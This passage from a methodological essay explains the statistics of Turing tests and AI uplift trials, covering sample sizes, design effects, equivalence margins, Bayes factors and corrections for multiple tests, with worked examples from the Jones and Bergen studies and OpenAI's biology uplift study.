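For a two-sided cut-off of 5 percent, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. The first term in the bracket reflects how far from 50 percent a result has to be before it counts as significant. The second adds a margin for bad luck, so that four out of five experiments clear that bar if the true accuracy is *p*. For an accuracy of 60 percent,

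*n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10]² ≈ 194 games.*

An experiment needs 47 games to distinguish accuracy from chance if the true accuracy is 70 percent, and 783 if it is 55 percent. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number of games needed.

Comparing two systems with each other takes more games than comparing one with a fixed 50 percent, because both results are uncertain. If both rates are near one half and each system plays *n* games, the smallest difference that the experiment will detect 80 percent of the time is about

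*2.8 × √(0.5 / n)*

With 100 games each, that is 20 percentage points.

Jones and Bergen aimed for 100 games per condition in the 2024 two-party test. That was plenty to show that GPT-4 was more convincing than ELIZA, but a little low for comparing GPT-4 with real people. In the earlier search on their website, people had led the best GPT-4 prompt by about 16 points. If that was the true gap, 100 games per condition gave roughly a 65 percent chance of detecting it, and an 80 percent chance would have required about 143.

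The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 included far too few games to detect a small difference. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from GPT-4 doing 10 points worse to GPT-4 doing 17 points better. Detecting a true difference of 4 points would take about 2,450 games per system. Jones and Bergen's failed prediction that GPT-4 would win is therefore weak evidence that the two were equally convincing.

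All these calculations depend on a guess about the true rates, and the guess can be badly wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a 153-person laboratory trial, assumed that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed, but the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent.

### Repeated players

The formula applies to independent games. The 2024 test met that condition fairly well, because each participant played only once. When people play several games, each person's results are related. Four verdicts from one unusually sharp interrogator provide less information about interrogators in general than one verdict from each of four people.

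Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for it:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of games per person and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, people). When everyone is equally skilled, ρ is 0 and another game with the same person is as informative as a game with a new one, but when each person always gets the same result, ρ is 1 and extra games add nothing. The formula is best known from trials that randomly assign whole clinics or classes. Most values of ρ in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, though the range is very wide.

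Suppose 50 interrogators each play four games against the same system, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, so the 200 games provide as much information as about 154 independent ones. If ten interrogators play 20 games each instead, the design effect is 2.9 and the 200 games are equivalent to only 69. However many games those ten people play, the total can never be equivalent to more than 10/ρ, or 100, independent games. A team that wants to detect 60 percent accuracy with four games per person needs 194 × 1.3, or about 253, games and therefore 64 interrogators.

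The five-minute PNAS studies were less exposed to this problem than they look. The 284 participants produced 1,023 games, but each interrogator was due to meet GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt only once, so its win rate rests on about one game per interrogator. Human witnesses are a less obvious source of repetition, since each was due to play four games and some probably competed against the same AI system more than once. If about a quarter of all games involved that system, each of its games would share a human witness with an average of 0.75 of its other games. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect would be 1.075, which widens the confidence interval by about 4 percent.

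Repetition can also help when the same interrogators play against both systems being compared, as most did with GPT-4.5 and Llama. With one game against each system and ρ at 0.1, this design needs about 10 percent fewer games than one that gives each system a separate group of interrogators.

Instead of assuming a value for ρ, researchers can estimate the variation between people from the data with a mixed-effects model. A simple one for a Turing test is

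*log-odds that interrogator i is right against human witness j's opponent = β₀ + β₁ × persona + uᵢ + wⱼ*

The fixed effects, β₀ and β₁, describe the average accuracy and the effect of the persona prompt. The random intercepts, uᵢ and wⱼ, move the prediction up or down for each interrogator and each human witness. In the model, these intercepts follow bell curves centred on zero, and fitting the model estimates how wide the curves are. It also pulls the estimates for people with extreme records toward the average. Someone who was right four times out of four gets an above-average intercept, but their predicted accuracy is still below 100%.

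Jones and Bergen used a model of this kind to test the persona prompt, with random intercepts for the interrogator and for the language model. The intercept for the language model is of limited help because only GPT-4.5 and Llama played with both prompts, and two language models are too few to estimate how much language models vary.

### Adding more of the right thing

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose a model's true win rate varies from one reasonable prompt to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A team that plays 500 games with a single prompt will measure that prompt's win rate to within about 2 points. But the result will typically differ from the model's average across prompts by about 10 points, and playing more games with the same prompt won't help. Splitting the 500 games evenly across ten prompts reduces the typical error to about 4 points.

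The actual variation may be larger, since *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* found a wide spread of pass rates. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the PNAS results may depend on their persona prompt and call for more rigorous work on which features of a prompt matter. Estimating how GPT-4.5 usually performs would require testing many prompts, although one is enough to show that it can pass.

Before recruiting, a team therefore has to decide what it wants to generalise to:

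| The result should hold for | What the team needs more of |
|---|---|
| Other interrogators | Interrogators, rather than games per interrogator |
| Other human opponents | Human witnesses |
| Other ways of instructing the model | Prompts |
| Other kinds of work, in an uplift trial | Tasks |
| Language models in general | Models |

### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study will often miss a real effect. If it does find one, the estimate is likely to be too large.

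Suppose interrogators can identify a system 55 percent of the time and a team runs 50 games. The result will be significant only if the interrogators are right in at least 33 games or at most 17, which has about an 8 percent chance of happening. Significant results in the right direction will have an accuracy of at least 66 percent and an average of 68 percent, so the true 5-point advantage over guessing will appear to be 18 points on average. About one in 35 significant results will point the wrong way, suggesting that interrogators do worse than chance. With 783 games, the average significant result would be less than 1 point too high.

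*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls overstating the size of an effect a type M (magnitude) error and getting its direction wrong a type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an example from that paper, a study with 6 percent power. The study's significant results would overstate the true effect almost tenfold on average and have the wrong sign 24 percent of the time.

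Low power is common even in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the trials it examined had a median power of only 13 percent to detect their true effects. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. Benchmarks have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that significant differences between language systems become more exaggerated as test sets get smaller.

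An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. A team that believed the 68 percent in the example would calculate that 59 games were enough for a replication. If the true accuracy were 55 percent, that replication would have only about a one in ten chance of succeeding. If it failed, readers might blame the second team or a change in the model rather than the exaggerated first estimate.

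The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. The average of all the 50-game experiments would be close to 55 percent, which is another reason to publish every preregistered result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. Selecting for significant results probably contributes to this gap.

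### Calculating power after the experiment

When a result isn't significant, researchers sometimes calculate observed power, which is the power their study would have had if the true effect were equal to the one they observed. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists observed power among common reporting errors.

*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains why observed power, which is calculated by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one, adds nothing to the p-value. For a given test, the p-value completely determines the observed power. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50 percent, and higher p-values correspond to lower power. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 passed in 54 of 100 games, which gives a p-value of 0.42 against a 50 percent pass rate and an observed power of about 13 percent.

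Of two non-significant studies, the one with the higher observed power also has the lower p-value, so it provides *more* evidence of an effect. This contradicts some researchers' argument that if a study had high power and still found nothing, there is probably nothing to find. Hoenig and Heisey recommend looking at the confidence interval instead. For GPT-4's pass rate, a similar interval from a Bayesian analysis shows that values from 44 to 63 percent remain plausible.

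A power calculation made after an experiment can still be valid. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating calculations made beforehand as always desirable and later ones as always suspect. Gelman and Carlin recommend making them both before and after, as long as the assumed effect comes from outside the study. The 65 percent figure above for GPT-4 and real people meets this condition because it uses the gap from the earlier website study. It implies that a significant result would probably have been somewhat exaggerated, but it can't turn a non-significant result into evidence of no difference.

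### Stopping early

Recruiting people is expensive, so a team may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking repeatedly at the usual p-value cut-off produces too many false positives, but the team can plan to use a stricter cut-off at each check. With five evenly spaced checks, a cut-off of about 0.016 each time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent. The maximum sample is then nearly a quarter larger than in a study with a single analysis, although the team can often stop before reaching it.

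*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that teams monitor data quality during the study and decide in advance what would make them pause or stop, such as too many suspiciously fast responses. Jones and Bergen used a looser rule for their undergraduate study, recruiting between 100 and 200 participants depending on how many were available. This does no harm if availability really decides when recruitment ends, but readers have to trust that nobody looked at the win rates before deciding to stop.

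A team can also use Bayesian methods. It starts with a prior, a distribution describing which effects are plausible, updates it as data arrive, and stops when the evidence for or against an effect reaches a level fixed in advance. This doesn't remove the exaggeration, however. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cites simulations in which underpowered studies that stopped early overestimated the effect. A well-chosen prior partly corrects this by pulling noisy estimates towards zero, but a prior that expects large effects can make the overestimate worse.

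### Should the cut-off be 0.005?

Uplift trials tend to be small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues covered had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 55 people in each of two groups can reliably detect a difference in success rates of about 27 percentage points if around half of the participants succeed.

For new claims that AI causes some effect, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a much stricter significance cut-off of 0.005 instead of 0.05, following a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues for science in general. It also recommends describing results as suggestive, strong or very strong evidence rather than as significant or not. It allows a less strict cut-off for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

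The case for the stricter cut-off of 0.005 is strongest in a new field where most ideas are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80 percent power. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, they will find 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their discoveries will be false. At 0.005, with samples large enough to keep the same power, only about 5 percent of their discoveries will be false. *Principles and Guidelines* adds three reasons for the stricter cut-off: early studies set precedents, researchers have many choices, and companies and governments may act on the results.

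A correction to the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues changed a p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. Under the stricter rule, the original result would have been only suggestive, so the correction would have mattered much less. In the PNAS paper, GPT-5's win rate of 59 percent in the 15-minute test was above chance with a p-value of 0.023, or 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. That result would also miss the stricter cut-off, while GPT-4.5's wins over real people would meet it easily.

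Keeping 80 percent power at the stricter cut-off takes about 70 percent more games:

| True accuracy | Games needed at 0.05 | Games needed at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 81 |
| 60% | 194 | 330 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,329 |

For uplift trials, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. Detecting an effect that size at a significance threshold of 0.005 takes about 170 to 300 people per group. A trial of median size would have about a 45 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations at the usual 0.05 threshold, and about a 17 percent chance at 0.005. Testing whether AI helps one kind of participant more than another takes roughly four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size.

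If researchers adopt the stricter cut-off without recruiting more people, they will make fewer false discoveries but miss more real effects. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, they would find 50 of the 100 real effects instead of 80. They would also overestimate the size of the effects they found by about 29 percent on average, instead of 12.

That trade may be a bad one when testing whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Missing a real effect could then do more harm than a false alarm, and a very strict cut-off makes a miss more likely. Applying the rule would be even worse in a Turing test that a machine passes when interrogators are *not* significantly better than chance, because a stricter cut-off makes the test easier to pass. With 194 games, a machine that interrogators identify 60 percent of the time has a 20 percent chance of passing at a cut-off of 0.05, and about a 50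 percent chance at 0.005.

The 0.005 rule is therefore useful for judging a surprising claim that AI has an effect, if the sample is large enough, but it is a poor default for ruling effects out. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its recommendations improves research.

### The case for not seeking power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) came to almost the opposite view after a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet without AI. The task was a common three-day procedure for getting harmless bacteria to produce a protein.

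Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the paper counts four successes with ChatGPT and three without. But the researchers had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, and by that measure their table shows three successes with ChatGPT and two without.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. They say that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather divide the task into steps, record the mistakes at each one, and describe how people use the AI. They also argue that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

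A few participants can be enough to reveal a common problem that a success rate would not show. In early runs, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who used o1 said that its long answers slowed them down. If a problem affects 30 percent of users, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of five participants will encounter it.

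The argument is weaker for the question of whether AI helps. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift. For first attempts, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points in favour of the control group to 73 points in favour of the ChatGPT group. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

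Differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants, since the usual ways to handle them are random assignment and a larger sample. If the true success rates were 20 and 60 percent, as on the first attempts, 25 to 30 people per group would be enough for 80 percent power. Measuring several steps per person gives more detail, but the design effect applies to those steps too, because they are repeated measurements of the same ten people.

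Some decisions also require a yes or no answer. Paskov and colleagues note that AI developers have committed to risk thresholds based on evaluations, and a company has to decide whether a model has crossed one.

As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the AI group be about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1 percent probability means about 100 people. They reason that this would let researchers detect successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. But 100 people have only a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such success, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300. Romero-Severson and colleagues also give no clear reason why an attacker's probability of giving up should equal a participant's chance of success.

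They concede that larger studies are better, all else being equal. They recommend one or more large future experiments, possibly run by a consortium, to identify the steps where AI helps people and then turn those steps into benchmarks for newer models.

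## What does a result near 50 percent mean?

A small sample makes a Turing test easier to pass if the machine passes by *not* being identified significantly more often than chance. In most experiments, by contrast, researchers want a large sample because it makes the result they hope for easier to show. Suppose interrogators can pick the person over a certain machine 70 percent of the time. In an experiment with only ten games, they would have to be right in at least nine to do significantly better than chance, so the machine would pass about 85 percent of the time.

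Hayes and Ford raised this problem in 1995 in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. They wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing, a mistake known as confirming the null hypothesis. Nobody can specify completely how hard to look for something that may not be there, and a critic can always ask what would have happened if the researchers had looked harder or differently.

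In a Turing test, looking harder means finding a better judge. Hayes and Ford gave an example from Turing's original game, in which the judge has to tell a woman from a man. Linguistic research had suggested that American women used a wider range of colour words than American men, who would call both crimson and scarlet "red". A judge who knew this would have an extra clue, and further research might reveal more. A machine that passes may be a perfect imitation, or the judge may not have known what to ask.

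Their two other objections are weaker. They argued that an experiment of this kind can't measure partial progress, but a win rate over many games does, and in the five-minute PNAS studies the win rates ranged from 22 to 73 percent. They also argued that half of all humans would fail, because the judge has to call one of the two witnesses a machine. That is true of a single game, but two equally convincing people who played each other many times would each win about half.

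### Four explanations

When interrogators are right about half the time, there are at least four possible explanations:

- They can't tell the machine from the human witnesses.
- Many of them are careless and guess.
- They can tell to some extent, but there are too few games to show it.
- They do better than chance in some games and worse in others, and the two cancel out.

A weak-system condition such as ELIZA helps researchers detect careless guessing. Jones and Bergen also point out that interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human in 2024 were on average 73 percent confident, although careless people can be confident too. A confidence interval shows whether there were too few games. Researchers have to break the results down to find effects that cancel each other out.

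*Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (Arita, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of effects that cancel each other out. At a Japanese science festival in October 2024, visitors read two critiques of each of five paintings, one based on a human expert's text and one by GPT-4o, and chose the one they thought was human. The 60 people who gave valid responses were right 51.4 percent of the time, which looks like guessing.

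The published totals and p-values imply that accuracy was between 51 and 63 percent on four of the paintings and 32 percent on the fifth, Goya's portrait of the family of Carlos IV. The human critique of the Goya was a single satirical line comparing the scene to a grocer who had won the lottery, and many visitors took it for a machine's misreading. Without the Goya, visitors were right in 56.3 percent of 229 judgments, with a 95 percent interval from about 50 to 63 percent if we treat the judgments as independent. Visitors may therefore have had a modest ability to recognise the human critiques, but their low accuracy on the Goya brought the overall result closer to 50 percent.

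Arita and colleagues call the Goya exceptional and report the results both with and without it, but still conclude that the visitors' judgments were close to random guesswork. They had no weak-system condition, such as a critique written for a different painting, so they can't distinguish between visitors who read carefully but couldn't tell the difference and visitors who were in a hurry. Many visitors said they based their judgments on the accuracy of the content, which suggests that at least some read carefully.

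The preparation of the texts also made the visitors' task harder. GPT-4o rearranged the experts' critiques into three paragraphs and removed facts that nobody could infer from the picture. The team regenerated any of GPT-4o's own critiques that contained obvious errors.

### Llama's 49 wins in 108 games

The hardest result to interpret in the PNAS studies is Llama's win rate with the persona prompt among the undergraduates. It won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 36 to 55 percent. The interrogators' true accuracy could therefore be 50 percent, but it could also be 60.

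Jones and Bergen used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, in this case a win rate below 50 percent. That test normally gives a p-value of 0.17 for these data. The paper reports half that, 0.08, because Jones and Bergen applied a common correction in reverse.

The usual Bonferroni correction protects researchers who run several tests from reporting chance results as discoveries. *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?* explains that it divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so a team that runs two tests with an overall cut-off of 0.05 uses 0.025 for each. Doubling both p-values has the same effect. Critics consider the correction too conservative, especially when there are many tests.

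In each study, Jones and Bergen tested two persona-prompted models, each of which would pass if its result was not significant. Doubling the p-values would have made it easier for both to pass. Halving them is equivalent to raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.10, which makes a difference easier to detect and a pass harder to get. For the stronger hypothesis, that the models beat people, a significant result counts in the model's favour, so the usual correction of doubling the p-values makes that hypothesis harder to support.

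The choice makes a considerable difference to the power of a test with 108 games:

| True interrogator accuracy | Usual correction (0.025) | No correction (0.05) | Reversed correction (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 67% | 79% |
| 55% | 18% | 27% | 40% |

Even with the reversed correction, Llama would have passed about one time in five if the undergraduates' true accuracy in identifying it was 60 percent, and three times in five if it was 55 percent. The reversed correction increases power, but it also makes a truly indistinguishable machine fail one time in ten instead of one in twenty.

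Whether a model passes can also depend on reversing the correction. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 42 percent of its 76 games. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.09 and describe the model as indistinguishable from humans in that study. They did not halve this p-value, perhaps because their central hypothesis covered only the persona-prompted models. Halving it would have given 0.04, and the model would have failed.

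*Reversing Bonferroni* (2021) proposes a similar correction for a different situation, where a conclusion depends on several results all being significant. If neither of two effects is real, independent tests at 0.05 will both be significant in only one in 400 experiments. A cut-off of about 0.22 for each test would raise the combined error rate to 5 percent and greatly increase power. However, if only one effect is real, the chance of wrongly confirming both can be as high as 22 percent. The paper recommends using the method only for preregistered analyses, which is good advice for the Turing test too.

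Halving a p-value lowers the risk of wrongly declaring a pass, but it is a rough fix because that risk still depends on the number of games and could take almost any value.

### Testing whether a difference is small

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers start by assuming a difference large enough to matter, and declare the machine equivalent only if the data rule it out. A small sample therefore makes it harder for the machine to pass.

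They first have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as no difference that matters. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a machine is equivalent to the human witnesses if its true win rate is between 40 and 60 percent. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. For Llama's result among the undergraduates, which has a standard error of 4.8 points, they are:

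- Is the win rate above 40 percent? *z = (45.4 − 40) / 4.8 = 1.12*, so p = 0.13.
- Is the win rate below 60 percent? *z = (45.4 − 60) / 4.8 = −3.05*, so p = 0.001.

Both tests have to be significant, so the result depends on the larger p-value, and Llama fails. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side. Llama's interval runs from 37.5 to 53.3 percent, so its lower end is outside the margin.

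A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests, because it checks only whether the machine might be worse than people by more than the margin. Llama fails this test too. With a margin of 15 points instead of 10, Llama passes both.

The same calculation for all the persona-prompted models gives:

| Model and study | Win rate | 90% interval | Non-inferior (10 points) | Equivalent (10 points) | Equivalent (15 points) |
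|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, undergraduates | 45.4% | 37.5–53.3% | No | No | Yes |
| Llama, Prolific, 5 minutes | 64.7% | 58.1–71.4% | Yes | No | No |
| Llama, Prolific, 15 minutes | 55.6% | 49.0–62.3% | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, undergraduates | 69.2% | 61.8–76.5% | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5, Prolific, 5 minutes | 75.5% | 69.7–81.3% | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5, Prolific, 15 minutes | 59.3% | 52.7–65.9% | Yes | No | No |

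None of the six results shows equivalence within 10 points. GPT-4.5 fails the test because its win rate was too high, and Llama's result among the undergraduates is inconclusive. With 108 games, even a perfect imitation would have little more than a one in three chance of passing the 10-point equivalence test. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 214 games, or about 856 with a 5-point margin.

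GPT-4.5's results don't depend on confirming a null hypothesis. Its whole interval lies above 50 percent in both populations, so it would be non-inferior with any margin. Guessing can't explain this result, and too few games would only have made it harder to obtain. Jones and Bergen make this argument themselves, and it answers the statistical part of Hayes and Ford's objection.

A better group of interrogators might still catch GPT-4.5. The 15-minute study tested one version of this concern, that interrogators would do better with more time. In the five-minute games, they had been more accurate against Llama when the conversation lasted longer (p = 0.01). But interrogators given 15 minutes identified persona-prompted Llama only 44 percent of the time.

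### Where the margin comes from

Whether Llama passed among the undergraduates depends on the choice of a 10-point or 15-point margin. Jones and Bergen did not report a margin, and a team that chose one after seeing the data could decide the outcome.

One way around this is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does so. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make a trivially small effect significant, so testing for any difference from chance would have been pointless. For Llama and the undergraduates, the smallest margin is 12.5 points, which means the data rule out an interrogator accuracy above 62.5 percent at the 5 percent level. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and warns against presenting them as proof of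 equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that a difference of that size would be unimportant.

An equivalence margin needs a justification even when it is chosen in advance. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) tested whether the success rates of AI systems were equivalent within 10 points. The study's internal protocol specified this margin, but the archived materials contain no justification for it based on costs or statistical power. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) takes a more principled approach for language models that label data alongside people. It measures how much human annotators typically differ from each other and sets the margin at a fraction of that, such as 0.5 or 0.8. Researchers could do something similar for a Turing test by having pairs of people compete as witnesses and measuring how much their win rates vary. If people often win 60 percent of their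 games against each other, a 10-point margin is reasonable.

An equivalence test also needs an accurate standard error. In *BEAGLE* (2026), a study of a program that simulates students, 71 people made 852 judgments about whether records of students at work were real. They were right 52.8 percent of the time, which was not quite significantly different from 50 percent (p = 0.053). The researchers then tested for equivalence using d′, a measure of how well people can tell the two kinds of record apart. They set a margin of 0.3, which corresponds to about 58 percent accuracy when choosing between two records side by side, and the test supported equivalence within that margin (p = 0.038).

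However, each person made 12 judgments, and the standard error matches what one would get from 852 independent judgments. If some people were slightly better at the task than others, with an intracluster correlation of 0.02, the p-value would rise above 0.05. The result is good evidence that people found the task hard, but the claim of equivalence is fragile.

### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. It can provide evidence for or against the null hypothesis, whereas a p-value can only provide evidence against it. *Impact of social isolation on grey matter structure and cognitive functions*, a brain-imaging study, gives the conventional labels, under which a factor of 3 to 10 is moderate evidence and 10 to 30 is strong.

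If every game against Llama was a coin toss, the probability of exactly 49 wins in 108 games is 4.8 percent. The alternative hypothesis needs a probability distribution over win rates. If all win rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely, so is every number of wins from 0 to 108, and the probability of 49 is 0.9 percent. The ratio of these two probabilities, the Bayes factor, is about 5 in favour of chance, which is moderate evidence.

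That alternative is unrealistic, because it puts most of its probability on win rates that nobody expected, such as 5 or 95 percent. If the alternative is instead that interrogators have some skill, with an accuracy somewhere between 50 and 70 percent, the probability of 49 wins is 3.8 percent and the Bayes factor falls to 1.3, so the data hardly favour either hypothesis. If the alternative is an accuracy of exactly 55 percent, the data favour it over chance by a factor of 1.6.

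I find the second comparison the most informative of the three, since it matches the question that the experiment was meant to answer.

The choice of alternative matters as much here as the margin does in an equivalence test, and a team should register it in advance for the same reason.

### Thirty percent, fifty percent or the human rate

All these tests compare the machine with a target. Three targets are in common use, and the lowest is the 30 percent that people took from Turing's forecast. Arita and colleagues use it to say that GPT-4o's critiques comfortably passed, but the critiques would have passed even if visitors had been right 70 percent of the time. In the PNAS studies, the minimally prompted GPT-4.5 and Llama would also pass, with combined win rates of 36 and 38 percent, although interrogators could usually tell them from people. Even ELIZA is not clearly below 30 percent, since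 it won 27 percent of its 73 games on Prolific, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 38 percent.

The 50 percent target suits a three-party test. In a two-party test, the pass rate also depends on how readily interrogators say "human", so the better target is the pass rate of real people in the same experiment.

Whether a model passes depends on the target. In 2024, GPT-4's pass rate of 54 percent was well above 30 percent and close to 50 percent, but below the 67 percent that real people reached. The 90 percent interval for the gap between people and GPT-4 runs from about 2 to 25 percentage points, so GPT-4 would fail a non-inferiority test against people even with a generous margin of 20 points. In the later replication with students, Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4o exceeded all three targets.

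### Which mistake costs more?

A Turing test can wrongly pass a machine that people can detect, or fail one that they can't. The first mistake exaggerates what the machine can do. The second could lead a bank, for example, to rely on its staff to notice when they are chatting with a machine. No cut-off guards fully against both mistakes, so researchers should choose one based on how the result will be used.

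In studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, a null result is usually the reassuring one. An early study of this kind led to a dispute over a routine statistical correction. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on research tasks related to biological threats. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

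OpenAI tested five outcomes on each of five tasks in both groups, applied a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, and found no significant differences. It noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome and so made no correction.

OpenAI does not say how many tests the correction covered. If it covered all 50 combinations, the cut-off for each test would have been 0.001. With 25 people per condition, a one-sided test has a little over a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation at a cut-off of 0.05, but a below 10 percent chance at 0.001.

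Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate and hid a real risk. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that a non-significant result in such small groups can't show that there is no effect.

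Marcus was right about the direction of the error, and OpenAI's discussion says that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in this kind of research. His case that the effect was real is weaker. He noted that the experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which has a 1 in 32 chance if each task is a coin toss, but the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. And unless OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, picking it afterwards because it is significant also means choosing the test based on the data. Marcus proposed a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without the correction, which would avoid both problems.

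Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the correction as the critics' main objection. He argued that neither this study nor a similar one by the RAND Corporation, which had 15 teams of three, should be treated as conclusive. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the dispute is no longer very relevant to the risk from AI, but the same statistical problem arises whenever a developer reports that a model had no significant effect.

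OpenAI summarised its finding as "at most a mild uplift". This claim sets an upper limit, so the right way to support it is a non-inferiority test, in which the researchers choose the largest uplift they consider tolerable and show that the top of the confidence interval is below it. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how large an uplift would be dangerous. The sample was also too small for a reassuring answer. With 25 people per condition, the 90 percent interval would have reached almost half a standard deviation in GPT-4's favour even if both groups had the same average score. Lowering that limit to 0.2 standard deviations would take about 135 people per condition.

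## Who should take part, and do results carry over to other people and newer models?

With the persona prompt, Llama 3.1 won 45 percent of its five-minute games with the undergraduates and 65 percent with the Prolific workers. The 19-point gap has a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 32, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other five AI systems, including ELIZA, also did better with the Prolific workers. Across all games, the students picked the human 61 percent of the time and the Prolific workers 47 percent.

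### Students and Prolific workers

Lower attention among the Prolific workers can't explain the whole pattern, because careless guessing moves a win rate towards 50 percent from either side. It could have raised ELIZA's win rate from 18 to 27 percent, but it couldn't have raised Llama's from 45 to 65, and it would have lowered GPT-4.5's, which rose from 69 to 76. It's also unclear whether they paid less attention. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) found that Prolific workers passed attention checks more often than undergraduates did.

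The students may have been better interrogators, but the two studies can't show that because they differed in participants' average age (21 versus 39), reward (course credit versus money), prompts and dates.

Each group also supplied its own human witnesses. The student witnesses may just have chatted in a more recognisably human way, without the student interrogators being any sharper. Researchers could separate the effect of the witnesses from that of the interrogators by mixing the groups, with the software randomly assigning each interrogator a student or a Prolific worker as the human witness.

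Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground, since they could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. This is plausible but untested. The students did better with all but one of the questioning strategies that Jones and Bergen compared, which suggests that local questions explain only part of their advantage. Common ground also offered limited protection, because GPT-4.5 still beat the students' own classmates in 69 percent of games. To measure the effect of common ground, researchers could randomly assign interrogators a human witness from their own university or from another one.

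### Fifteen minutes and a different model

The five-minute studies may also not have given interrogators enough time, so Jones and Bergen added the preregistered 15-minute study after releasing the first two studies as a preprint. In it, 205 Prolific workers completed 396 games. Each worker was supposed to play two games as interrogator and two as witness, and nobody could end a game early. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the five-minute studies.

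| AI witness | Win rate on Prolific, 5 minutes | Win rate on Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 75.5% | No longer available |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | Not tested | 59.3% (89 of 150) |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 64.7% | 55.6% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 16.8% (16 of 95) |

GPT-5 and Llama both passed by the registered criterion, so tripling the time was not enough to expose them.

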